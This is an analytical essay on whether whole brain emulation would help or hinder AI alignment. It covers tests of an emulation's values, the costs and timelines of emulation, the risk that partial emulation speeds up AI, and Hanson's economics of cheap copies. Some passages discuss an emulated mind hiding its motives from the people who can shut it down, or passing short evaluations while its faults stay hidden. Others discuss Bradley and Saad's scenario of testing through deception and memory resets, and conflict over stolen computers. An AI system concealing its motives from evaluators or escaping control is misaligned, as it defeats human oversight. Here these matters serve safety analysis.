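Zanichelli and colleagues give an example of how a questioner could expose a convincing imitation. If a program has learned to imitate someone by studying her diary, and is asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible memory. A true emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't. The pharmacist could therefore write down private memories and seal them before her scan, so that the builders could compare them with the emulation's answers. This would be a good test of whether the scan had captured her past, but not of whether the emulation had kept her values, because someone can remember a promise perfectly and no longer care about keeping it.

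To test an emulation's values, the builders would have to watch what it does when being honest or kind means giving up something it wants. They could save its state and run the same temptation many times with small variations, which nobody can do with a living person. If the emulation resisted in all 300 independent trials, the builders could be about 95% confident that it gives in less than 1% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. But an emulation that faced a thousand similar choices a day could still give in several times daily. The 1% limit also applies only to situations like those in the trials, and to the emulation as it was during them.

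Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model on whether it shows a person's defining traits, how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, and how long it can go on learning. A short conversation reveals little about the last two. An emulation that is accurate for only 30 seconds would do well in a 30-second test, and restarting it before each question would hide faults in its learning. An emulated person would also have strong reasons to please whoever can switch her off. If the original was good at hiding her motives, an accurate emulation would be just as good at it.

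The builders could also examine the emulation's inner workings. Byrnes argues that they would have to know what each part of the brain is for, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a model that behaves correctly is accurate enough, or what is missing from one that behaves incorrectly. For instance, if they knew which neurons track loneliness, they could check whether those neurons respond after the emulation has spent a week alone.

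Animals would allow longer comparisons. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay would start with flies and mice and then move on to small primates, using tests that ordinary scientists could run and understand. Researchers could emulate a mother mouse, let the emulation learn for months, and see whether it still cared for its young as other mice do. Tests like this could show whether fear, hunger and parental care survive copying, but to test honesty the builders would have to observe a human emulation for months or years before giving it any power.

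## The case that emulation makes alignment easier

Suppose the tests went well and the builders had an emulation that they trusted. People who hope that emulation will help with alignment have proposed four uses for it:

1. Copies of trusted researchers could solve alignment at high speed.
2. Emulations could do the work that companies would otherwise build AGI to do, which would make a ban on AGI easier to keep.
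3. Engineers could improve an emulation step by step until it became a superintelligence that still had human values.
4. AI designers could study or consult an emulation to find out what people value.

Byrnes (2023) names the first three in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, while arguing for better brain maps. The fourth comes from a reviewer of that post, who adds that it might work even if the emulation were too slow for any other use.

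### Trusted researchers at high speed

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, starts from the danger of an arms race in which developers give up safety for speed. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and ran emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, the researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures.

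Salamon sees other advantages too. Emulations would be more or less like people, so society could prepare safeguards for them before they existed. Managers could test an emulated researcher repeatedly from the same saved state, then give her a narrow role in which her behaviour was predictable. Faster computers would also speed up the emulations, helping them keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

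The 4,000-year figure depends almost entirely on the assumed speed. At five times human speed, roughly the most that present hardware would allow, a four-year lead gives 20 years. Leads in today's AI race are also much shorter than four years. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the usual gap between the top American developers at a few months or less, and their lead over China at no more than 6–12 months in most cases.

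| Lead | Research time at 5× | Research time at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, as with the bomb | 20 years | 4,000 years |
| Twelve months, the top of Amodei's range for China | 5 years | 1,000 years |
| Three months, between US companies | 15 months | 250 years |

Running more copies can make up for some of the missing speed. A hundred emulations working for four years at five times human speed would do 2,000 years of work, though each would have only 20 years to think about the problem. At about $350 million a year each, they would cost $140 billion in total. Some alignment research also depends on experiments that emulations cannot speed up. If testing an idea means training a model for three months, a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed would wait 250 subjective years for the result.

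A bigger problem is that the lead would probably run out before the first emulation started work. If AGI comes first, building an emulation would probably take another year or more, even with superintelligent help. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A company that waited a year for emulations would give up most or all of its lead over China, and its American rivals would pass it long before that.

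Governments could agree to make all AI developers wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports slowing down but calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the US lead is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Neither proposal is about emulation, but a slowdown of many years, unlike a six-week delay, might leave enough time to build one.

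The other way to gain time is to build emulations before AGI. Byrnes used to think this was impossible, because anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AI, and somebody would do so first. He became more hopeful when he imagined having a complete map of a human brain before anyone reached that understanding. Emulation might then come first by a year or two, "given enough effort and luck". Emulations running at five times human speed could do 5 to 10 years of research in that time. But Byrnes lists several reasons why emulation could still take years longer even with the map. The lead he describes is also over brain-like AI, not language models. In 2023 he expected language models to plateau before they could radically transform the world, but their progress since then makes that risky to count on.

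Even if the emulations arrived in time, they might not be safer than the AI systems available by then. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 forum memo behind many of the estimates of cost and speed, points out that researchers can see far more inside a language model than inside a brain, and will have put much more effort into testing and aligning it. One advantage of emulation is that colleagues would have seen how the researcher chosen for scanning behaved over decades. But none of that behaviour would have taken place inside a computer, among copies of herself, with the future of humanity at stake. She would also have to agree to a scan that destroyed her brain. According to the memo, a slightly inaccurate emulation could be "effectively drunk or insane".

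Trustworthy researchers can also make mistakes. A commenter on Byrnes's post worried that the first AGIs, even if aligned, might invent and release misaligned ones because they were not intelligent enough to set up proper precautions. The commenter thought emulations looked much better on alignment but had the same weakness.

Bostrom (2014) also points out in *Superintelligence* that a world that starts with emulations still faces a second transition, to AI, which is ultimately the more powerful technology. Suppose the move to superhuman AI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if ordinary humans manage it, and 10% if emulations do. If the arrival of emulations carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 14.5%, so starting with emulations is safer than the 20% risk of going straight to AI. If that first risk is 15%, the total is 23.5%, and going straight to AI is safer. With these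 numbers, the two routes are equally dangerous when the first risk is about 11%.

Bostrom also questions whether starting with emulations would make the change more gradual. It might, because emulations use computing power less efficiently than AI can. They would then have less spare hardware to spread to, and they would get ahead of humanity more through speed and numbers than through better thinking.

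### What an hour of their work would cost

An emulation costs about $40,000 an hour to run and does one to five hours of work in that time, depending on its speed. The memo compares this with a senior professional at $200 an hour, so an hour's work from the emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much as an hour's work from the person it copies.

AI is much cheaper still. A 2,000-word report takes a person three hours to write. A language model needs about 3,000 tokens, which cost 3 to 9 cents at the memo's price of $10–30 per million for leading models.

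| Who writes the report | Cost |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3–9 cents |
| Senior professional | $600 |
| Emulation at five times human speed | $24,000 |
| Emulation at human speed | $120,000 |

This comparison slightly understates the model's cost, because a model given a hard question may use many more tokens for reading and reasoning than it puts in its answer. If it used a million, the report would cost $10–30, and even the fast emulation would still cost roughly 1,000 times as much. The emulation also needs far more hardware. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips each. Cheaper chips would not close the gap, because they would reduce the cost of both.

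Distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the emulation does, might close the gap. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the brain's useful work takes about $10^{15}$ operations per second, thousands of times less than the detailed simulation needs. At that rate, an emulation could run on about 15 H100 chips for $30 an hour, which is less than the professional charges.

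Nobody knows whether distillation could get close to that figure. Engineers would have plenty of data if they could train the network on the activity of each brain region separately, but far less if they could use only the emulation's behaviour. The memo's guess is that distilling the next few seconds of behaviour would take fairly little compute, but that capturing how someone's beliefs change over years might require running the full emulation for years. A network trained on behaviour would also be an imitator, with an emulation as its demonstrator. It would need less compute because it no longer worked the way her brain does, but working that way was the reason for trusting an emulation in the first place.

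A government that badly wanted more of one particular researcher's work might well pay $350 million a year for an emulation of her, but costs that high are a much more serious problem for any plan that needs emulations in large numbers.

### Workers who make a ban easier to keep

The second use requires a very large number of emulations. A ban on AGI would be hard to maintain because whoever broke it could sell an almost unlimited supply of skilled work. If emulations already supplied that work, breaking the ban would be less profitable. The argument holds only if emulations could do most of the jobs employers want AGI for, at a price employers would pay, and if governments could permit emulations while stopping AGI.

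The price isn't achievable at current costs, and there isn't enough hardware either. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Together, those chips could run 5,000 emulations, with none left for the AI systems that people already use. Running day and night at five times human speed, each emulation would work 840 subjective hours a week, as much as 21 full-time workers. All 5,000 would therefore replace about 105,000 workers.

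A supporter could reply that a ban might last for decades, long enough for emulations to become cheap. If so, the ban would have held for those decades without help from emulations. Cheap emulations could still keep it from collapsing later, so the argument works best for a ban that starts strong and slowly weakens.

Emulations also probably wouldn't reduce the pressure for long. Salamon accepts that emulation is "not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so a world of emulations ends either in AGI or in a lasting halt to the research. Emulations would need rest and might refuse some jobs, so employers would still want systems that did neither. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a world where governments freeze AI at its 2030 level after a series of disasters. By 2080 a company is building emulations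 because the freeze doesn't cover them, and it hopes that networks of them will do more than the permitted systems can.

### Whether to fund emulation before a pause

If emulations can help only during a pause in AI development, someone who wants them ready by then might pay for the research now. The memo's rough estimate assumes that emulations would take 12 months to build once the pause began, and that $100 million spent beforehand would shorten this by 0.3 months, or about nine days. The saving is small because AGI would redo most of the earlier work, and because the hardest part, learning how neurons change, may have to wait for AGI anyway.

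Those nine days make a difference only if the pause collapses during them. A pause that ends earlier ends before the emulations are ready, with or without the money. If it lasts longer, the emulations arrive in time either way. Let $h$ be the chance per month that the pause collapses. The chance that the money decides the outcome is then about

$$h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

where $e^{-hT}$ is the chance that the pause lasts until the emulations are nearly finished and $h\Delta$ is the chance that it collapses in the last few days. If pauses like this last one month on average, the result is about one in 500,000. If they last 100 years on average, it is about one in 4,000. The most favourable case is a pause expected to last exactly as long as the building takes, so that $h = 1/T$:

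$$\frac{\Delta}{eT} = \frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\%$$

Such convenient timing is unlikely, so the memo uses 0.3%. It then multiplies by a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance that a pause is politically possible, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe if the emulations arrive in time. By this estimate, the $100 million would reduce that risk by about three in a million. Smaller sums would reduce the risk more per dollar, and the memo leaves open the possibility that $10 million might be worth spending.

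Most of these inputs are round guesses, and the result is proportional to nearly all of them. The figure of nine days matters most. If early work on mice and on learning rules saved three months, the best case would rise from 0.9% to about 9%. The memo allows a saving that large only for the whole field's spending over 20 years. Someone who expects AI to be slow to replace laboratory work could reasonably choose a figure higher than nine days. The estimate also counts only the benefit during a pause, so it leaves out any medical or scientific value of the research.

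### Improving a person into a superintelligence

The third use would avoid handing the future over to a separate AI. Engineers would start with a good person and make her more capable in small steps, checking after each one that she was still good. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a true emulation could make itself more intelligent and then somehow prevent AGI from killing everyone.

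Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", meaning a program so tangled that changing one part affects others. But variation and selection improved brains without anyone understanding them, and engineers could improve emulations the same way. They could vary an emulation's biology or education, then copy any version that did well. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman.

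Engineers who try variations on an emulation can easily select for the wrong traits, because they can measure intelligence with puzzles but have no equally good test of whether someone is still kind. Suppose each improvement has a 99% chance of leaving the emulated pharmacist's values intact. The chance that 100 improvements all do so is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Engineers could raise that figure by restoring a saved copy after every bad change, but only if they noticed the change. According to the memo, they would probably find it harder to interpret changes to a brain than changes to an artificial system whose design they controlled. Ordinary drugs already alter people's personalities, and making someone much more intelligent is a far larger intervention.

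An improved emulation would also need to stay ahead of AI. AI systems would probably be better from the start and easier to improve, so everyone else would have to stop improving their AI systems while the engineers worked on the emulation. A team under time pressure would be tempted to make larger changes and test them less. Each improvement needs months of observation before the next, so this use depends on a long pause even more than the others do.

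### A specimen of human values

The fourth use is much less demanding, because the emulation could be slow and one or a few might be enough. An AI system under development could ask the pharmacist what she would want in an unfamiliar situation, or learn from how she reached her decision. The Foresight Institute, which funds research on emulation, brought 60 experts to Berkeley in May 2024 to discuss whether emulation and related technologies could guide the alignment of AGI. In its summary of the workshop, the institute hopes that emulation could "advance our understanding of human nature in such a way that enables alignment".

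An emulation would have two advantages over a living adviser. Researchers could ask it the same question many times from the same saved state, so that no answer affected the next. They could also follow what happened in its brain while it decided. This might help them distinguish what someone wants from the mistakes she makes, which they cannot do from behaviour alone. If the circuits for craving and for considered approval are distinct, researchers could see which of them led a smoker to light a cigarette. They would still have to decide which one counts as her values, because a scan would not show that.

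The obvious objection is that designers can already ask living volunteers, who can answer surveys and take part in experiments without having their brains destroyed. The memo adds that language models trained on human writing already contain a rich model of human values. This is a good reply for questions about what people in general think. It is weaker for one person's particular views, which digital twins mostly miss, but that person is usually available to ask, and asking her costs far less than $40,000 an hour.

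Some philosophers would like to know what people would value after centuries of careful thought. No living person can reflect for that long, but an emulation in principle could. At five times human speed, a century of reflection would take 20 years and cost about $7 billion. The emulation would also have to stay accurate through a hundred years of learning, and nobody could check the result against the original person. According to the memo, this is the hardest case to emulate, speed up and validate.

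Studying part of the brain might be enough to help with alignment. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne argue that a map of the deep-brain circuits behind reward, self-control and social behaviour could give AI designers "vital clues", and such a map could exist long before any complete emulation. According to the Foresight workshop summary, supporters of low-fidelity approaches also expect to learn something useful for alignment faster and more cheaply than a full emulation would allow.

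### What these uses would do to the emulations

An accurate emulation might well be conscious, and she would remember having been a person with a home and a job. All four uses involve running her for other people's benefit. Salamon's plan goes further, since it relies on testing her repeatedly from the same saved state and keeping her in a controlled role. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which guards can watch every inmate, and concedes that moral objections might prevent the plan.

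Bradley and Saad describe what such a programme could involve. Their invented company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It deceives her into thinking she has escaped, to see whether she will copy herself or attack her enemies. When she chooses badly, the engineers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again. They put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her good behaviour survives them. Once she is working, they keep returning her to productive moments. For office work, they find it works best if she believes she has just had a nap after a nice vacation.

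Most people would call this monstrous if anyone did it to a human. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs: creating Emma for such a purpose, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her political rights. The company would have to justify all ten. It could not easily justify deleting dangerous copies as self-defence, because it created them knowing the danger, and many posed no immediate threat. Bradley and Saad compare deleting them to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could one day cause a catastrophe.

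The scale of Emma's ordeal depends on computers much faster than anyone expects soon. One stage of her training lasts about 10 million subjective years but takes less than two years of ordinary time. If each copy ran at five times human speed, the company would need about a million copies running in parallel to finish in that time. The wrongs don't depend on scale, though. The test described earlier, in which builders repeat one temptation 300 times, already means ending 300 short lives or erasing 300 sets of memories.

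Consent might remove some of the objections. Emma never agreed to anything, whereas a researcher who volunteered for scanning could agree beforehand to being tested, deceived and reset, much as participants in psychology experiments sometimes agree to being misled. Her emulation would remember agreeing. But the emulation is the one who has to live with the arrangement, and she might change her mind. If the builders then restored her from the scan and asked again until a copy said yes, that agreement would mean very little. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about consent that results from earlier deception and brainwashing.

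They conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until these problems have answers, though they don't say that ethical alignment of the systems is impossible. Treating an emulation well would also make her less likely to turn against her builders. The builders could pay her, store her old copies instead of deleting them, and let her refuse a test or leave the project. She would then be much more like an ordinary colleague, and they would have to judge her trustworthiness largely as people judge each other's, without the unlimited retesting that was supposed to make her safer than either a human or an AI.

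## The case that emulation makes alignment harder

All of these uses need a finished emulation, which could take decades to build. Benson-Tilsen thinks the danger lies in those decades. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he grants that a true emulation would help humanity enormously, but argues that research towards one would help AI companies first. He says he formed these opinions recently and is not an expert in neuroscience. Other critics worry more about what would happen once the first emulation was running.

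### Harm from half-finished emulations

Benson-Tilsen's argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can reach a whole brain emulation without first producing partial ones.
2. Any partial emulation good enough to count as real progress contains some of what makes brains capable.
3. AI developers will take whatever they find useful in it.
4. Faster AI progress makes human extinction more likely.

He uses "partial brain emulation" broadly, to include systems that cannot speak or think. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, and so would the tools for making one.

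The first premise holds because some parts of the brain are much harder to copy than others. Researchers can reach the surface more easily than the deep regions, and they understand common cell types better than rare ones. Benson-Tilsen expects a long series of expensive, noisy and incomplete results, with some parts of the brain still uncopied well after the others are done. In principle, though, a team could have nothing for years and then get everything at once when its scanner worked.

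He therefore thinks emulation research does harm until it fully succeeds. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of producing a true emulation, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and a 60% chance of stalling after discoveries that raise the risk by 1 point. The chance of success lowers the expected risk by 0.5 points and the chance of stalling raises it by 0.6, so the project does slightly more harm than good on average. If stalling raised the risk by only half a point, the project would be worth doing. The argument depends on how much AI developers could gain from unfinished emulation work.

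Some groups are already looking for the brain's core algorithm. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish is developing AI models inspired by the human brain and has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Bezos. Flourish wants its models to need far less power than language models do, and says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of its neuroscientists, who wants to collect brain data at several scales to "support the discovery of the core algorithm". He adds that another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding.

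These investments are good evidence for the third premise, though they don't show that brain data will improve AI. They also make it less likely that an emulation project would reveal something nobody else was about to find. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a race to finish an emulation might make sense if one of these groups had already found the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. Otherwise, he thinks a determined emulation team could still discover something the others had missed.

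### Whether a team could avoid giving anything away

The usual reply is that a team could copy a brain without learning how it thinks. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* recounts a discussion in which Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much, because emulation need not depend on understanding the brain's algorithms. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay similarly argued that developers' ability to read every activation in a language model has not given anyone a theory of intelligence.

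Benson-Tilsen agrees that pure copying is logically possible. A team with a scanner that recorded every atom could simulate the atoms without learning anything about thought. But no such scanner exists, and people who argue that emulation is feasible usually propose shortcuts, such as simplifying the neurons or training a model to fill in what the scan missed. Builders can't choose good shortcuts without learning something about which details matter. A team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, which other people could use without understanding it.

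The same commenter proposed starting with small animals. Benson-Tilsen replied that while the careful team moved on from its mouse, someone else could take the emulated mouse cortex, make it many times larger and train it as part of an AI system. The commenter thought that even a superintelligence grown from a chimpanzee's brain would probably be better aligned than a scaled-up language model. Benson-Tilsen answered that he was worried about what a less careful group would train from the same material, not about the careful team's chimpanzee. Nobody has emulated a mouse's cortex, so nobody knows whether an enlarged one could learn anything that existing AI systems can't.

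He also argues more generally that plans to protect humanity with an emulation often assume it could do something AI companies' systems can't, such as quickly making itself more intelligent. If so, the project must at some point have put that ability into a computer, probably before the emulation was complete, and others could take it. This is a strong objection to any plan in which an emulation outthinks AI, but a weaker one if people want the emulation for its motives. A trustworthy emulated adviser no cleverer than existing AI might still be useful, and AI companies would gain little by taking her abilities.

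A single project could in theory keep its discoveries secret until it finished. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could keep them secret through so many years of work. Staff change jobs, and outsiders can learn a lot just from hearing that something is possible.

Or the team could leave out plasticity, hoping that the dangerous algorithms are in the slow chemistry and that fast electrical signals are enough for useful thought. Such an emulation would not stay accurate for long, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be about as useful as a language model. A commenter asked whether many short-lived copies could make up for this by dividing problems among themselves, as in Christiano's scheme. Benson-Tilsen was sceptical about copies that last two minutes, or even 30 minutes. He found the idea more plausible at five or ten hours and thought a month was probably enough. But a copy that stays accurate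 for a month has to learn and remember as the person would, so its builders would need the plasticity they had hoped to leave out.

### What a wiring map gives away

Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at a true human emulation would probably create dangerous capabilities first. He disagrees about wiring maps, which he thinks would help alignment much more than they would help anyone build AGI.

His reason is that a map shows the brain at a single moment. A map of the cortex would mostly record the results of learning, much as a file of a language model's parameters records the results of training but contains little information about the training program. Neuroscientists have also written tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of it. Byrnes therefore expects a complete map to add little about how the cortex learns and far more about the steering system,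 which is much less uniform.

Byrnes thinks the order of discovery matters. If researchers understand the cortex before they understand how the brain decides what to treat as rewarding, developers could build a brain-like AI and want it to feel compassion, but not know how to make it do so. He thinks neuroscience is heading that way, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning areas. They study how a reward changes the brain, but few ask how the brain decides what is rewarding. Byrnes doesn't expect AI companies to answer that question, since they can build AGI without the answer.

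Benson-Tilsen is unsure whether mapping alone would do harm, but he doubts it would do much good. A whole-brain map would include the cortex, and the human cortex may differ from a mouse's in ways that give AI developers new ideas. He also suspects that Byrnes's research is safe partly because it avoids the hardest problem. A drive that keeps a person kind might not keep a far more intelligent mind kind once that mind could examine and rewrite its own goals. He thinks nobody can understand this problem without studying how intelligence works.

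They also disagree about how far to trust such arguments. Many people have promised a lot of alignment progress in exchange for a little AI progress, and both men think the results have been bad. Benson-Tilsen compares the funder to someone at a used car lot where one of the cars is probably a good deal, but the buyer can't tell which and should shop elsewhere. He applies this to his own work too, and now thinks it was probably a mistake to publish a paper he co-wrote on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Byrnes answers that dismissing every such proposal because of its predecessors is the same mistake as ignoring all warnings of disaster because earlier ones proved false.

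Some of this depends on when AGI arrives. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, so he thinks there is a lot of time to lose. Byrnes puts the chance of that somewhat below 50%. He hopes for a basic map of a human brain by about 2040, or 2050 if money is short. If AGI arrives in the next five to ten years, which the 2026 forum memo on emulation describes as likely, the finished map will come too late to do good or harm before then, though the methods and the animal data would exist sooner.

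### How much faster AI would arrive

Even if emulation research produces insights that AI developers can use, it may not speed up AI by much. The same memo sorts 20 major advances in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. Only two drew on it heavily, the original idea of a neural network and a 1989 design that became standard for recognising images. Five had a weak connection to it, and the other 13 had none, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

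From this record, and from how small neuroscience budgets are beside AI budgets, the memo guesses that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress. A $100 million investment in emulation would equal about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. The expected acceleration is therefore

$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365\ \text{days} \approx 0.8\ \text{days}$$

with a range from 0.2 to 4 days. The date of AGI makes no difference to the result. If AGI is further off, the $100 million is a smaller share of all the neuroscience done before then, but there is also more AI progress left for neuroscience to speed up.

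The memo calls this negligible, but it estimates that the same $100 million would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by only about three in a million. If an extra year to prepare for AGI would lower that risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise it by about 22 in a million, roughly seven times the benefit. On the memo's figures, the investment does net harm if an extra year would lower the risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points.

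Benson-Tilsen doesn't dispute that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far. He thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough to offer much, and that a project close to a true emulation would offer a great deal. The memo includes a similar scenario, with a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that brings AGI five years closer. That would raise neuroscience's share to 10%, but the expected acceleration from $100 million would still be under three days. But these figures are averages, and most of the money they cover achieves nothing important. Benson-Tilsen's claim is about the rare project that nearly succeeds, so a low average doesn't refute it.

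The calculation also assumes that ordinary AI research continues. One commenter argued that leaks from emulation research hardly matter, because either governments will ban AI research or AI companies will build superintelligence without insights from brains. Benson-Tilsen replied that even during a ban, theoretical work and small experiments would be hard to track, and emulation research would keep supplying them with ideas. The more effectively a pause stopped other AI research, the larger the share of the remaining progress that would come from studying brains. This is a serious problem for supporters of emulation, because emulations would be most useful during a long pause.

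### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

Now suppose that a team built a true emulation before AGI and gave nothing away. Bostrom's point about a second transition would still apply, since somebody would probably build AGI later. Let $E$ be the risk of catastrophe from the arrival of emulations, $A$ the risk from AGI if it comes first, and $A'$ the risk from AGI if emulations are there to manage it. Emulation first is safer only if

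$$E + (1-E)A' < A, \quad\text{or}\quad A' < \frac{A-E}{1-E}$$

If AGI alone carries a 30% risk and emulations carry a 10% risk, developing emulations first lowers the total risk only if it reduces the later risk from AGI to below about 22%, a cut of more than a quarter. If AGI came first and went well, emulations would add no comparable second risk, because the AGI would be powerful enough to manage their arrival.

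Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that the second transition would be more dangerous than the first, but still prefers to start with emulations. He thinks the first transition would carry little risk because the world already has billions of minds with human intelligence and none has taken over, psychologists and psychiatrists have some experience in spotting antisocial people, and a brain's tangled design would make it slow to improve. He also expects the risk of the second transition to fall a lot, because the public would probably want to upload unusually ethical people. These people could then work on alignment and give AI systems much more feedback to learn from than ordinary people could.

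Parts of Eth's argument look too hopeful. He relies on Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think 1,000 times faster than people, but the first ones would probably be at most five times faster. He also expects small mistakes to be tolerable because brains are resilient, but small chemical changes can alter how someone feels and decides. He concedes that if emulations had to compete for work, employers would choose them for profit rather than ethics.

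Bostrom also objected that a team aiming for emulation might end up with brain-inspired AI. Eth agrees that this would be a worse outcome than either an emulation or an AI designed from scratch. An AI designed from scratch can at least be orderly, and an emulation has a person's compassion, but brain-inspired AI could be as messy as a brain without having any compassion. Making an AI more like a human brain would therefore make it less safe at first, and safety would improve only as the AI came close to being a complete copy.

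This possibility could change the result of the earlier calculation. If emulations cut the later risk to 15%, starting with them would carry a total risk of 23.5%, well under 30%. But if one attempt in four produced brain-inspired AI instead, with a 50% risk of catastrophe, the average risk would rise to about 30%, eliminating the advantage of starting with emulations.

Eth therefore supports speeding up emulation only where this doesn't make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first. He recommends work on nanoscale probes, tiny devices that would record from inside a living brain, because he thinks emulation is unlikely without them. But he expects the probes to advance neuroscience in general, and progress in neuroscience is one of the two main things that brain-inspired AI needs. His recommendation is right only if the probes would help emulation more than they would help brain-inspired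 AI.

### Sudden arrival, stolen computers and conflict

Emulations might also cause a catastrophe without AGI. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the risk probably depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) modeled how suddenly brain emulation could arrive. He generated 100,000 random scenarios, each with its own dates for when computers, scanning and neuroscience would be good enough. Emulation becomes possible when the last of the three is ready. Computers came last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

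If computers are the last of the required technologies to be ready, a million dollars buys at most one emulation at the start, and earlier emulations of smaller animals will have given plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure, during which computers have kept getting cheaper. A million dollars might then buy hundreds of emulations immediately. In the top quarter of Sandberg's results the number is at least several billion, and in the top tenth it is at least $10^{16}$, though he is unsure how plausible the most extreme scenarios are. If scanning comes last, the first emulations may all be copies of a few people.

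The percentages depend heavily on the inputs, which were mostly Sandberg's guesses. When he used different data on computing costs, neuroscience came last in 51% of scenarios and computers in 32%. At the memo's price of $40,000 an hour, a million dollars would run one emulation for about a day, so an emulation built on present hardware would change the world slowly. The danger of sudden change comes from a late breakthrough, and most forecasts put human emulation late.

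Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before anyone fully understands them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start. One emulation, or one owner, would presumably find it harder to get far ahead of a larger group. This fits Byrnes's hope of having a complete map stored before anyone works out how the cortex learns.

Much of the remaining risk depends on computer security. If owners can protect their processors, anyone who wants more emulations has to buy or rent the machines to run them, and Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe. If processing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise world politics more. A government with a few emulated hackers could use each captured data centre to run more of them, and its rivals might attack first to avoid falling behind.

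People could steal the emulations too. A thief who copied the pharmacist's file could deceive her, threaten her and restore her from the file each time she refused to help. Stealing and running her would be difficult at first. Her synapses alone would fill about 2.7 petabytes, which would take 25 days to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, and the thief would need some 20,000 chips to run her. Better computers and networks would make both easier.

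Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing emulation technology would make it safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, and possibly more dangerous if they can't. They see some reason to expect that the computers can be secured, so they tentatively recommend developing emulation with open science and open-source software. But that policy would also give every AI company free access to each partial emulation along the way, which Benson-Tilsen wants to prevent.

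## Robin Hanson's The Age of Em and the values that competition selects

If emulation technology became public, anyone with enough computers could copy a person and put the copies to work, and employers would have a strong reason to do so. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) works out what might follow if these emulated people, or ems, were cheap. He applies standard economics, physics and psychology to topics ranging from how em cities would be cooled to how ems would swear. *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It) quotes him as focusing "on expectations, rather than on hopes or fears", so the book describes what he thinks will happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. His ems are faithful copies of real people, but their society ends up with values that many readers would reject.

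The forecast rests on four assumptions:

- Builders can emulate a brain without understanding it, then copy the em as easily as any other software.
- They can change an em's mind only through a limited set of "tweaks", many of them similar to the effects of psychiatric drugs.
- Other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so there is plenty of work for ems to do.
- Markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and governments fail to limit copying worldwide.

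### How copying drives down wages

A factory can build another machine in weeks, but another skilled worker takes two decades to grow up and train. This shortage keeps wages well above what a worker needs to survive, and copying would end it. Suppose a million programmers earn $50 an hour each, and an em of one of them costs $2 an hour to run. Each extra copy earns $48 an hour more than it costs, so somebody will make more copies, and the wage will fall as they compete for work. If having four times as many programmers halves the wage, then with $N$ programmers the hourly wage in dollars is

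$$w = 50\sqrt{\frac{10^6}{N}}$$

| Programmers, human and em | Hourly wage | Gain from one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50 | $48 |
| 4 million | $25 | $23 |
| 39 million | $8 | $6 |
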